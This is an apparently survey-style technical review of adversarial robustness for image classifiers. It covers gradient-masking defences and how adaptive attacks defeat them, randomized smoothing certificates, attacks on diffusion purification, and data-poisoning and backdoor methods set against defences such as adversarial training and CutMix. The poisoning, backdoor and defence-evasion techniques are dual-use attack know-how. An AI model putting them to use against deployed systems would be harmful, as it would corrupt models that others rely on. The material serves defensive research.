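∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the transformed picture g(x).

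Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but it still gets there. For random defences the workaround is Expectation over Transformation (EOT). The attacker draws the random transformation t many times and averages the gradients:

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))].

This finds a change that works on most draws, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one the defender will make.

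Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested all nine that claimed robustness against a white-box attacker without offering a proof, and kept to each paper's threat model.

| Defence | How it works | Data | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
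| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from an input's distance to its neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Quilting, JPEG and the others above | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random units in the network | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
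| PixelDefend | Moves the picture towards a more probable one, using a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with the closest one that a generator can make | Handwritten digits | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on PGD attacks | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains on attacks made against an earlier model | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

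Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Six of those fell completely and Defense-GAN fell partly. The two based on adversarial training did not mask gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy that their papers had claimed. (The 15% for cascade training is at about half the usual perturbation budget, and its inventors had reported 16%.)

Some of the seven defences had looked strong in their developers' tests. PixelDefend had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack. Random resizing had kept 32.8% under the strongest attack its developers tried. They dismissed an attack over many more random patterns as "computationally impossible", but averaging over random draws was enough to defeat the defence. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training fell from a reported 80% to 30%, well below adversarial training alone. Its developers had trained the network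 against an attack that the encoding weakened, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because its generator, a network trained to produce realistic digits, can also produce digits that the classifier gets wrong. A perfect search for the closest digit the generator can produce would return such an input unchanged, and accuracy would be 0%. The actual search is imprecise, and its errors happened to disrupt many of the attacks.

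JPEG compression is still a weak defence against attackers who know about it. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages, where a seller could tamper with the images. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% when the attacker was unaware of the defence and 8.3% when the attacker knew about it. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The test covered only 60 pages, but the drops are far larger than the margins of error.

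OWASP's *Threats through use* lists noise, smoothing and JPEG compression as measures against evasion, but warns that their security often rests on gradient masking, which doesn't stop black-box attacks because they don't use gradients. It also describes a defence that applies so many random transformations that averaging over them takes too much computation. However, this reduces accuracy on clean inputs so much that the developer has to train the network with the transformations in place. Athalye and colleagues would not count the extra computation as robustness, because they argue that a defence is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

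### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing also uses noise, but its guarantee does not depend on how hard the attacker tries. Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed it as a provable defence, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise. It works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on pictures with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every colour value.
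2. To classify a new picture, make many copies, add fresh noise to each, and return the class that gets the most votes.
3. From the winner's share of the vote, p, calculate a radius R. No change to the picture with an L2 norm below R can alter the result.

If p is above one half, the radius is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution: the number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve below which a share p of it lies. For p = 0.9 this is 1.28. So if σ = 0.5 and 90% of noisy copies come out as "cat", the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64.

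The proof considers the worst classifier that fits the votes. Suppose the attacker moves the picture by a distance d, so that the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The developer knows only that 90% of the original cloud counts as "cat". The arrangement that hurts most is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, with the other 10% of the cloud beyond it. That boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the original picture. After the move, the share of "cat" votes is

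Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This share is 75% at d = 0.3 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64. "Cat" wins at any smaller distance, and it wins by at least as much with any other classifier that fits the votes. The argument holds for a network of any design or size, which is why smoothing scaled to ImageNet when other methods with proofs did not. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the vote shares alone cannot justify a larger radius.

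The noise is much larger than the change it protects against. With σ = 0.5, the typical noise on a CIFAR-10 picture has an L2 norm of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius. Training only on clean pictures does not prepare a network for such noise, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without noise in training.

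### What the certificate costs and what it leaves out

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the developer has to estimate it by sampling and use a cautious lower limit. If the model labels 90 of 100 copies "cat", the true share could be as low as 78% at 99.9% confidence, which shrinks the certified radius from 0.64 to 0.38. If it labels 90,000 of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is 0.63. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per picture, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on one graphics card. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 4σ.

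A prediction without a certificate is much faster, taking 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But the program has to abstain when the vote is too close, which happened on 12% of ImageNet pictures with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also force it to abstain by making the vote close.

More noise gives larger radii but lower accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results below, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the vote classifies correctly with at least the stated radius. Without smoothing, the same kind of network classifies about 76% of clean pictures correctly.

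| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

These radii are small. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000 colour values, so an evenly spread change with L2 norm 0.5 moves each value by a third of one brightness level. The L-infinity budget of 4/255, common in ImageNet tests, allows changes with an L2 norm of up to about 6. On CIFAR-10, the radius of 0.64 in the worked example corresponds to about three levels per value. Covering every change of up to eight levels per value would take a radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires 99.975% of the vote.

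A sticker on a road sign, a rotation or a change of hue can easily exceed the certified radius. Researchers have extended smoothing to some other norms and to geometric changes, but *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that this doesn't cover every change. Its certificates apply to the image in a prompt but not to the text.

A certificate also doesn't show that the answer is right, only that nearby pictures get the same one. OWASP cites work by Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, who changed pictures by more than the radius to produce adversarial examples that get a wrong label with a "spoofed" certificate. Bad luck in the sampling can also make a certificate false, though *LipNeXt* (2026) puts the usual rate below 0.1%. It describes even that rate as too high for security-critical uses, and the thousands of runs per picture as prohibitive. The guarantee also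 applies only to the vote, not to the original model. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) notes that this rules out smoothing where the output must match the original model's, as in physics simulations.

### Diffusion purification

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step, revived the idea of cleaning the input. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, which adds moderate noise to the picture, has a diffusion model remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The paper proved that clean and attacked pictures become statistically harder to tell apart as noise increases. Too much noise also destroys the picture's content, so the developer has to find an amount that drowns out the attack but leaves the content recognisable.

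In its first tests, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, DiffPure had 89.02% clean accuracy and 70.64% robust accuracy. The best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data had 65.24% robust accuracy. DiffPure also seemed to solve the problem of unforeseen attacks. In another test, a network adversarially trained for L-infinity changes scored 49.0% against those, 19.2% against L2 changes, and 4.8% against attacks that slightly bend the picture. DiffPure scored 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% against the same three attacks. Its inventors acknowledged that it was too slow for real-time use and could not deal with corrupted colours.

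Nie and colleagues tried to attack their own defence, DiffPure, properly, but denoising takes many steps, and differentiating through all of them in the usual way needs more memory than a graphics card has. They instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation, but small numerical errors can make the result inaccurate. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) used a shorter denoising process only to compute the gradient, and differentiated through it directly. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to 46.84%, and that of a related method, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. AutoAttack with the same improved gradients left DiffPure at 63.60%, because it is less effective than PGD with averaging against a randomised defence.

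*ADBM* (2024) argues that evaluations published after Nie and colleagues' were still too weak, because they used approximate gradients, too few attack steps or too few random draws. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that testing one purification per picture understates the risk, since an attacker can submit the same picture again. If each random purification has a 10% chance of failing, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

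The most thorough re-evaluation is *DiffBreak*, by Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024, revised February 2026). They found errors in every earlier implementation of the exact gradient, including one where rounding made the time steps differ between the forward and backward passes. They fixed these errors and also tested a stronger version of the defence, which purifies the picture several times and takes a majority vote.

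| Test on CIFAR-10 | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim: PGD with averaging | 46.84% | 24.06% |
| Kassis and colleagues: worst of ten purifications | 17.19% | 7.03% |
| Kassis and colleagues: majority of ten | 39.45% | 16.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues: majority of 128, low-frequency attack | 3.13% | 0.39% |

All but the last row use the budget of 8/255. The classifiers differ somewhat between the two studies, and Kassis and colleagues used only 256 test pictures, so differences of a few points mean little. Even with the vote, DiffPure scores below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network achieved. MimicDiffusion, a newer method with a reported score of 92.67%, dropped to 2.73% in the worst case and 25.78% with a vote.

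The low-frequency attack changes broad areas of the picture smoothly, so added noise doesn't mask the change. A perceptual similarity score limits the change instead of a norm, so the attack falls outside the threat model most defences are built for. It also cut an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 0.78%. This is at least as much evidence against using norms to measure what people notice as it is against purification.

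Purification fails because the denoiser is itself a neural network. Kassis and colleagues show that with correct gradients, an attacker can steer it into producing a picture that the classifier gets wrong. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers rarely restore the original picture and mostly weaken or redirect the attacker's change. It also explains why diffusion resisted attacks for longer than JPEG compression did. A diffusion model alters even clean pictures considerably, so an attacker has little success treating it as if it left them unchanged.

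The attacks do not always work, and they require a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), one attack on a diffusion purifier failed for lack of usable gradients, and a successful one occupied two data-centre graphics cards for two days on 64 pictures. Purification also works well against attackers who do not account for it. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026), a purifier raised accuracy on such attacks from 0% to 65.6%. That may be useful against casual attackers, but a developer should not report the figure as robust accuracy against informed ones.

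### Denoising with a certificate

The surviving version of the idea puts the denoiser inside randomized smoothing. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this so that developers could certify an existing classifier without retraining it on noise. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser and then the classifier, and the vote proceeds as before. Cohen and colleagues' theorem holds for any classifier, including a denoiser and a classifier joined together. An attacker may still manipulate the denoiser's output, but can't change the outcome of the vote within the certified radius.

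Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used an off-the-shelf diffusion model as the denoiser. They started it at the step where its noise level matches σ, as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains. Without any retraining, they certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5, which was 14 points more than any earlier method and 22 more than Cohen and colleagues. Kassis and colleagues left such certified versions out of their attacks. They object that certification takes thousands of samples per picture and that a change can exceed the radius unnoticed, as their low-frequency attack does. A developer can therefore prove robustness to very small changes, with a lot of computation, but noise and transformations offer no guarantee against larger ones. Adversarial training has held up better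 under adaptive attacks that stay within the size of change it was trained to resist.

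## Does adversarial training also protect against poisoned data?

Adversarial training works well against poisoning that makes small changes to correctly labelled training pictures to ruin a model's accuracy. A version that generates poisons during training also stops many attacks that target a single chosen input. But attackers have since built poisons specifically for adversarially trained models, and there is some evidence that adversarial training makes backdoors worse.

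### Why it might work

A poisoner who keeps the labels correct and the pictures normal-looking can make only small changes, like an attacker attempting evasion, and the same changes work for both purposes. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) put adversarial examples into the training set with their correct labels, and they lowered accuracy more than any earlier method designed for poisoning. Suppose the attacker alters a cat picture so that an existing model sees a dog. The label still says "cat", so a new model learns that these dog-like patterns mean "cat". The effect resembles training on wrong labels, and the resulting models could not even classify the original, unaltered training pictures. Random noise did not cause similar damage.

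If the poisoner's change fits within the perturbation budget used in adversarial training, PGD can remove it or replace it with a pattern associated with another class. The change then no longer reliably predicts the label, so the model has to learn from other features, such as the shape of the cat.

The OWASP AI Exchange also recommends adversarial training against poison triggers made by slightly altering training data. Its example is a set of subtly altered stop signs labelled as 35-mph speed limits. The argument above does not cover this example, because the labels are wrong. If a model ignored the alteration, these images would be equivalent to ordinary stop signs with a false label, and correctly labelled stop signs would have to outnumber them for the model to learn the right label.

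### A bound on the harm from small changes

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, turned the intuition into a theorem about untargeted poisoning. Let x be an original training picture with label l, and let x′ be the poisoned version, in which no value has changed by more than ε. The developer has only x′, and trains against every change p of up to ε. Since x is itself within ε of x′, it is one of the pictures that the training attack may choose. The worst loss near x′ is therefore at least as large as the loss at x. Averaged over all pictures, this gives

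average of J(θ, x, l) ≤ average of [ max over p of J(θ, x′ + p, l) ].

Adversarial training tries to minimise the right-hand side. For example, if a model gets 80% of the poisoned pictures right under the worst allowed attack, it must get at least 80% of the originals right too.

The argument holds only if the labels are correct and the training budget is at least as large as the poisoner's, measured in the same way. If the budget is smaller, x may lie outside the region the training attack searches, and then the bound no longer holds. If it is much larger, the bound holds but isn't very informative, because the worst-case loss is high. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will make the right-hand side small, and good results on new pictures still depend on the model generalising.

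Tao and colleagues tested six poisons on CIFAR-10, altering every training picture by up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy on clean test pictures.

| Change to the training pictures | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 94.3% | 85.2% |
| Each picture pushed towards another class | 15.7% | 17.3% | 84.2% |
| Each picture pushed towards its own class | 61.4% | 63.4% | 86.7% |
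| One computed pattern per class, pointing to another class | 9.4% | 10.5% | 86.4% |
| One computed pattern per class, pointing to its own class | 13.6% | 14.4% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern per class | 10.1% | 27.6% | 84.6% |
| Changes produced by a trained generator | 15.8% | 17.1% | 82.8% |

The random patterns are the most surprising case because they took about six seconds to make, compared with five days for the trained generator, yet they reduced an ordinary network to guessing among ten classes. The network apparently learned to recognise the faint pattern and little else, and clean test pictures don't contain it. With PGD training, none of the six poisons lowered accuracy by more than 2.4 points, but the training itself lowers accuracy by 9.4 points even on unpoisoned data.

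In practice, the training budget can be smaller than the theorem requires. When the poisoner could make changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5, the best training budget was about 0.4 for the computed class-wide patterns, 0.25 for the changes made separately for each picture, and 0.1 for the random patterns.

The kind of change the budget allows can matter more than the size of the change. Tao and colleagues used pictures that each join a simple handwritten digit to a photograph. Either half is enough to tell the two classes apart, but ordinary networks use only the digit, so they treat the photograph much as a poisoned network treats the cat. When the digits were shuffled at random, such a network scored 49%. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 anywhere in the picture, and their network scored 52%. Tao and colleagues let the training attack change the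 digit completely but not touch the photograph, and accuracy rose to 91%. They knew where the misleading clue was, which a developer facing real poison generally would not.

### Training against poisons made on the spot

Targeted poisoning calls for something different, because the attacker wants a wrong answer on one chosen picture and leaves accuracy elsewhere intact. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, replaced the evasion attack inside adversarial training with a poisoning attack. The developer doesn't know which picture the real attacker has chosen, so the method keeps picking stand-ins at random. One training step goes as follows:

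1. Take a batch of training pictures and put each one at random into a "poison" group or a "target" group. In the main tests, 75% went into the poison group.
2. Give the targets a false label, namely the most common label in the poison group.
3. Alter the poison group slightly, so that training on it would push the model towards the false label on the targets.
4. Put both groups back together with their original labels, and update the model on them.

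The third stage can use any known poisoning attack. Geiping and colleagues mostly used gradient matching, which alters the poisons until their gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient that would train the model to predict the false label. A real attacker runs 250 rounds of this on a substitute model. The defence runs only five, partly to save time, but has the advantage of working on the actual model as it trains.

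They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against several attacks. Poison Frogs and Bullseye Polytope make poisoned pictures resemble the target in the network's internal features. MetaPoison simulates several steps of the victim's training. The hidden-trigger attack plants a backdoor through small changes to the training pictures, and the visible patch that activates it appears only at test time. Where possible, the attacker knew about the defence and prepared the poison on a network trained with it.

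| Attack | What the developer trains | Success without defence | Defence trained on the same attack | Defence trained on gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | Whole network | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of an existing network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last layer only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
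| Poison Frogs | Last layer only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Gradient matching, variant | Last layer only | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against gradient matching also protected against the other attacks, so the developer doesn't have to guess the attacker's exact method. However, the numbers are rough because most come from about 20 trials. Even if an attack never succeeds in 20 trials, its true success rate could be as high as about 14%.

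The defence seems to work by making the network, in effect, treat poisoned pictures near the target as mislabelled. In an ordinary network, poisoned pictures that resemble the target pull it into their own class. The defended network instead puts the poisoned pictures near the target in the target's correct class, despite their labels.

Against gradient matching, training against poisons reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 92.0% to 88.3% and increased training time from 16 minutes to more than four hours. Ordinary adversarial training reduces accuracy more. In a test where the developer retrained only the last layer and the attacker used Bullseye Polytope on 1% of the pictures, adversarial training at 8/255 cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 5%, with 77.8% clean accuracy. Training against poisons cut it to 10%, with 88.6% clean accuracy, when the poison group made up three quarters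 of each batch. When the group made up only half, the attack still succeeded 70% of the time.

Two filters that discard suspicious training pictures did better than either in that test, stopping every attack while keeping accuracy above 91% and taking less than ten minutes. But Geiping and colleagues had given the filters the exact number of poisoned pictures, which a developer would not know, and the setting suited them because the poisons formed a visible cluster around the target. Filters also stop working when poison makes up much of the data. The poison-aware defence still reduced the attack's success rate when the attacker had altered 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the training set, to change the model's answer on one picture.

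Geiping and colleagues also tried running their defence inside the attacker's computation, but this weakened the attack because it masked the gradients. The best adaptive attack they found was to prepare the poison on a defended network. These tests are reasonable, but the inventors of a defence rarely devise the strongest attacks on it, as the history of input transformations shows.

### Poisons designed for adversarially trained models

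Tao and colleagues' theorem is about clean accuracy, but developers who use adversarial training usually also want robust accuracy, which poison can reduce without lowering clean accuracy. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) poisoned CIFAR-10 so that an adversarially trained network had more than 90% robust accuracy on its training images but less than 1% on test images.

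*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains how a small change can do this. Non-robust features are patterns that help predict the label but that a small alteration can reverse, such as the faint differences in pixel values that the linear cat classifier used. The poison strengthens these patterns while keeping them pointed to the correct class. It makes a cat picture look even more like a cat to the network, so the paper calls it a hypocritical perturbation.

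To see why it works, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and the data contain many weak features that each average 0.01 times the label. The poisoner, the training attack and the later evasion attack can all change each feature by 0.02.

- Without poison, the training attack can push a weak feature from 0.01 to −0.01. It now points the wrong way, so the model learns to ignore it.
- With poison, the feature starts at 0.03, and the training attack can push it only down to 0.01. It still points the right way, so the model goes on using it.
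- At test time the poison is gone. The feature is back at 0.01, an evasion attack pushes it to −0.01, and the model gets the answer wrong.

In this example, the developer needs a training budget of 0.03 to make the model ignore the weak features. Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of 2ε, twice the poisoner's budget, is always enough to cover evasion attacks of size ε. The poisoned picture is within ε of the original, and an evasion attack moves the original by at most ε, so every picture the attack can produce is within 2ε of the poisoned one. As with the earlier theorem, the developer must still reduce the worst-case loss.

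On CIFAR-10, with every training picture altered by up to 8/255, the results were as follows.

| Training pictures | Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 8/255 | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| Poisoned | 8/255 | 88.1% | 35.4% |
| Poisoned | 14/255 | 80.0% | 48.6% |

A developer who looked only at clean accuracy would think the model had improved. The larger budget restored robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Finding the right budget also takes several slow training runs, and a developer who does not suspect poison has little reason to do them.

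The attacker also needs control of most of the data. When 60% of the pictures were clean, robust accuracy under 20-round PGD was 49.2%, compared with 50.6% for a fully clean set and 37.6% for a fully poisoned one. Poisoning a whole dataset is realistic mainly for whoever publishes it. Tao and colleagues give the example of a company that releases data for outside review but doesn't want competitors to build robust models from it.

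Adversarial training does not fully protect clean accuracy either. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) lowered the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model by 13.31 points, with the perturbation budgets for poisoning and training both set to 8/255. This is about seven times the drop that earlier poisons caused, and as large as the drop from discarding 83% of the training data.

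Their method makes different classes share features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two variants, both based on the average position of each class among the network's internal features. The "push" variant moves every training picture away from the average of its own class, and the "pull" variant moves it towards the average of the nearest other class. Adversarial training could remove the easy but false clue that earlier poisons gave the model. This method adds no such clue and instead makes the pictures themselves less useful for telling the classes apart.

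This is consistent with the 2021 theorem, under which the loss on the original pictures is at most the worst-case loss on the poisoned ones. When classes overlap, training can't make that worst-case loss small, so the limit still holds but is too high to help much.

Wen and colleagues report that the attack also works against larger training budgets, other network designs and defences adapted to it, and when the attacker poisons only part of the data. They also describe a combined poison that harms both ordinary and adversarially trained models, for an attacker who doesn't know which the developer will use. Still, a loss of 13 points is far smaller than the roughly 80 points that simple poisons cause in ordinary training. Adversarial training removes most of the damage from untargeted poison, but the earlier consensus that adversarially trained models "can hardly be harmed" was too strong.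 The OWASP AI Exchange lists Wen and colleagues' paper as a reference for its advice but doesn't mention its findings.

### Backdoors

The theorem does not cover typical backdoors, because their triggers are too conspicuous and the poisoned images are often mislabelled. A 4-by-4-pixel patch covers only 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but it can change those pixels completely. Adversarial training with perturbations limited to 8/255 can't erase the patch.

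Adversarial training may even strengthen such a backdoor. Tao and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper that earlier experiments had found it could intensify backdoor attacks. A plausible explanation is that adversarial training makes a network rely less on faint features and more on prominent ones, such as a high-contrast patch that always appears with the same label. A faint trigger spread over the whole picture should work less well, since the perturbations added during training can mask it.

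The type of trigger also matters when the developer trains against patches directly. Geiping and colleagues put a small patch, either a noisy checkerboard or the Firefox logo, on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. They tried several ways of adding other patches during training, hoping the network would learn to ignore patches.

| Patches added during training | Success of checkerboard trigger | Success of logo trigger |
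|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% |
| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% |
| Large random noise | 33.9% | 54.5% |
| Computed worst case | 62.7% | 79.9% |
| Pieces of other training pictures | 25.8% | 25.6% |

Training with noise patches made the network ignore noise but gave much less protection against the logo. Computing the worst patch took six hours and hardly helped, probably because effective patches are hard to find by following gradients. Pasting in pieces of other pictures, a common form of data augmentation, worked best against both triggers. It took no extra time and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point or less. The backdoor still worked on about a quarter of attacked pictures, which is too many for a system that depends on never encountering a working trigger.

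### When the protection holds

The evidence for ordinary adversarial training is strongest when the labels are correct and no poisoned picture differs from its original by more than the perturbation budget used in training. If the model also has to resist evasion, the developer may need up to twice that budget. The developer doesn't know how much the poisoner changed the pictures, so they have to guess the budget, and a large budget lowers accuracy even if none of the data is poisoned.

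For untargeted poison, the developer may be able to avoid that drawback. An ordinary model that scores 10% on a trustworthy test set is obviously broken, so the developer can train normally first and use adversarial training only if accuracy collapses. If robustness matters, the test must also include attacks on clean pictures, because the hypocritical poison raises clean accuracy. Targeted poison and backdoors leave ordinary test results almost unchanged, so a developer who wants to use poison-aware training against them has to do so from the start, without knowing whether the data is poisoned.

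## Can distorting the training data remove poison?

Distorting the training pictures works best against faint, finely tuned poison that makes a model misclassify one chosen picture. It works less reliably against a pattern that runs through a whole class, because the developer has to find a distortion that destroys that pattern. Attackers who know about the distortion can often prepare for it, and distorting a picture does not correct a false label.

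### What a distortion has to break

A useful distortion destroys what the attacker added and keeps what the model needs to learn. How hard that is depends on how the poison works.

Gradient matching needs precise tuning because the altered pictures have to reproduce a particular gradient. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, found that effective poisons lie in small, sharp regions of high training loss. A slight further change to such a poisoned picture changes its gradient considerably, so it no longer pushes the model where the attacker wants.

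Poison meant to ruin accuracy in general is harder to remove by distortion. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found in *Availability attacks create shortcuts* that the changes added by such poison are almost linearly separable, so a classifier as simple as the one for cats and dogs could tell the classes apart from the changes alone. Random noise hardly hides this pattern because its effects mostly cancel out, as they did with the cat classifier.

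### Noise, smoothing and compression

Liu and colleagues tested plain noise as a defence against gradient matching on CIFAR-10. The attacker altered 1% of the training pictures by up to 16/255 and succeeded in 75% of trials. Adding fresh uniform noise of up to 32/255 to every picture throughout training cut the success rate to 0% and lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 91.6%. Gaussian noise also stopped every attack, but lowered accuracy by four points.

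Noise and smoothing did almost nothing against poison that covered the whole training set. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, a network scored 94.6% on clean test pictures after training on clean data, but about 7% after training on poisoned data. Adding noise to the poisoned data left the score at about 7%, and Gaussian smoothing, which blurs the pictures, raised it to 12%.

JPEG compression does better. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2023), in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, tried simple compression on 12 poisons of this type and restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) describes their treatments as JPEG at quality 10, conversion to greyscale, and rounding each colour value to two bits. These are harsh on tiny pictures, which probably explains part of the remaining gap of about 13 points.

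Much of the poison tends to lie in the fine detail that JPEG compression discards. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) measured how compression changes poisons aimed at image generators. Before compression, the changes to the pixels clustered around two values, as carefully computed changes often do. After compression at quality 25, the differences from the clean image formed a single bell curve, much like random errors.

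### Mixing pictures together

Mixup averages two or more training pictures and their labels, so an even blend of a truck and a deer has the label "half truck, half deer". CutMix pastes a random rectangle from one picture into another and splits the label in proportion to the area each picture covers. Developers already use both to improve accuracy.

In *DP-InstaHide*, Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) tested these distortions against a simple backdoor on CIFAR-10. They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on training pictures of one class, then added the patch to test pictures of another class and counted how often the network assigned those to the first class.

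| Training | Success, 10% of class patched | Clean accuracy | Success, whole class patched | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45.6% | 94.3% | 98.3% | 85.0% |
| Mixup | 23.9% | 94.4% | 99.8% | 85.3% |
| CutMix | 7.0% | 95.1% | 14.1% | 94.2% |

CutMix often covers the patch or cuts it out, so the network has to learn the class's real features. This also explains the nine-point gain in clean accuracy when the whole class carried the patch. Mixup only fades the patch. If every picture of the class has one, a half-strength patch always comes with a half-strength label, and the network can still learn to associate the two.

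The 14.1% is an average over 20 runs. The team's earlier paper, *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020), reported 36% from only four runs. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) points out that CutMix can also spread a backdoor, since a pasted rectangle may carry a complete trigger into a harmless picture.

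Mixing also protects against some targeted attacks. In the 2021 tests, mixup and CutMix each cut the success rate of Poison Frogs from 80% to 5%. The success rate of Convex Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisons in the network's feature space, fell only from 95% to 70% with mixup and 50% with CutMix. For a hidden-trigger backdoor, the rate fell from 60% to 20% with mixup and 10% with CutMix.

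Gradient matching is a harder test because the attacker can adapt it to the defence. In the 2020 paper, the informed attacker prepared the poison on a network trained with the same augmentation as the victim's. Cutout blacks out a random rectangle in each picture. MaxUp makes several altered copies of each picture and trains on the one with the highest loss.

| Training | Success, attacker unaware | Success, attacker informed | Clean accuracy |
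|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two pictures | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four pictures | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with four cutouts | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

Despite the paper's title, the two methods that nearly stopped the unaware attacker cost 4.6 and 6 points of accuracy. Four-way mixup also lost most of its effect once the attacker knew about it. (With 20 runs per figure, CutMix's better result against the informed attacker may be chance.)

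Mixing training examples does not protect a model when the whole training set is poisoned. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, accuracy was 16% with mixup and 10% with CutMix.

### Friendly noise

Strong noise hides poison but also obscures the picture. Liu and colleagues therefore look for the largest change to each picture that leaves the model's output nearly the same. For a picture x, they choose the noise e that minimises

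D(f(x + e), f(x)) − λ · ‖e‖₂, with every entry of e between −16/255 and +16/255.

D is the difference between the two outputs, as in TRADES, and λ sets how much the size of the noise, ‖e‖₂, counts. The resulting noise is concentrated in parts of the picture where the model tolerates changes. Training then goes as follows:

1. Train for five epochs with random noise, so that the model has a rough idea of the classes.
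2. Compute the friendly noise once for every picture.
3. Continue training with the friendly noise added, plus fresh random noise each time a picture comes up.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that makes only faint changes to the training pictures. In the last two rows, the developer retrained only the final layer of an existing network.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
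|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching, 8/255 | 50% | 0% | 93.6% | 91.6% |
| Gradient matching, 16/255 | 75% | 0% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| MetaPoison | 45% | 20% | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Sleeper Agent | 91.7% | 31.2% | 93.4% | 91.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% | 35% | 92.1% | 79.4% |
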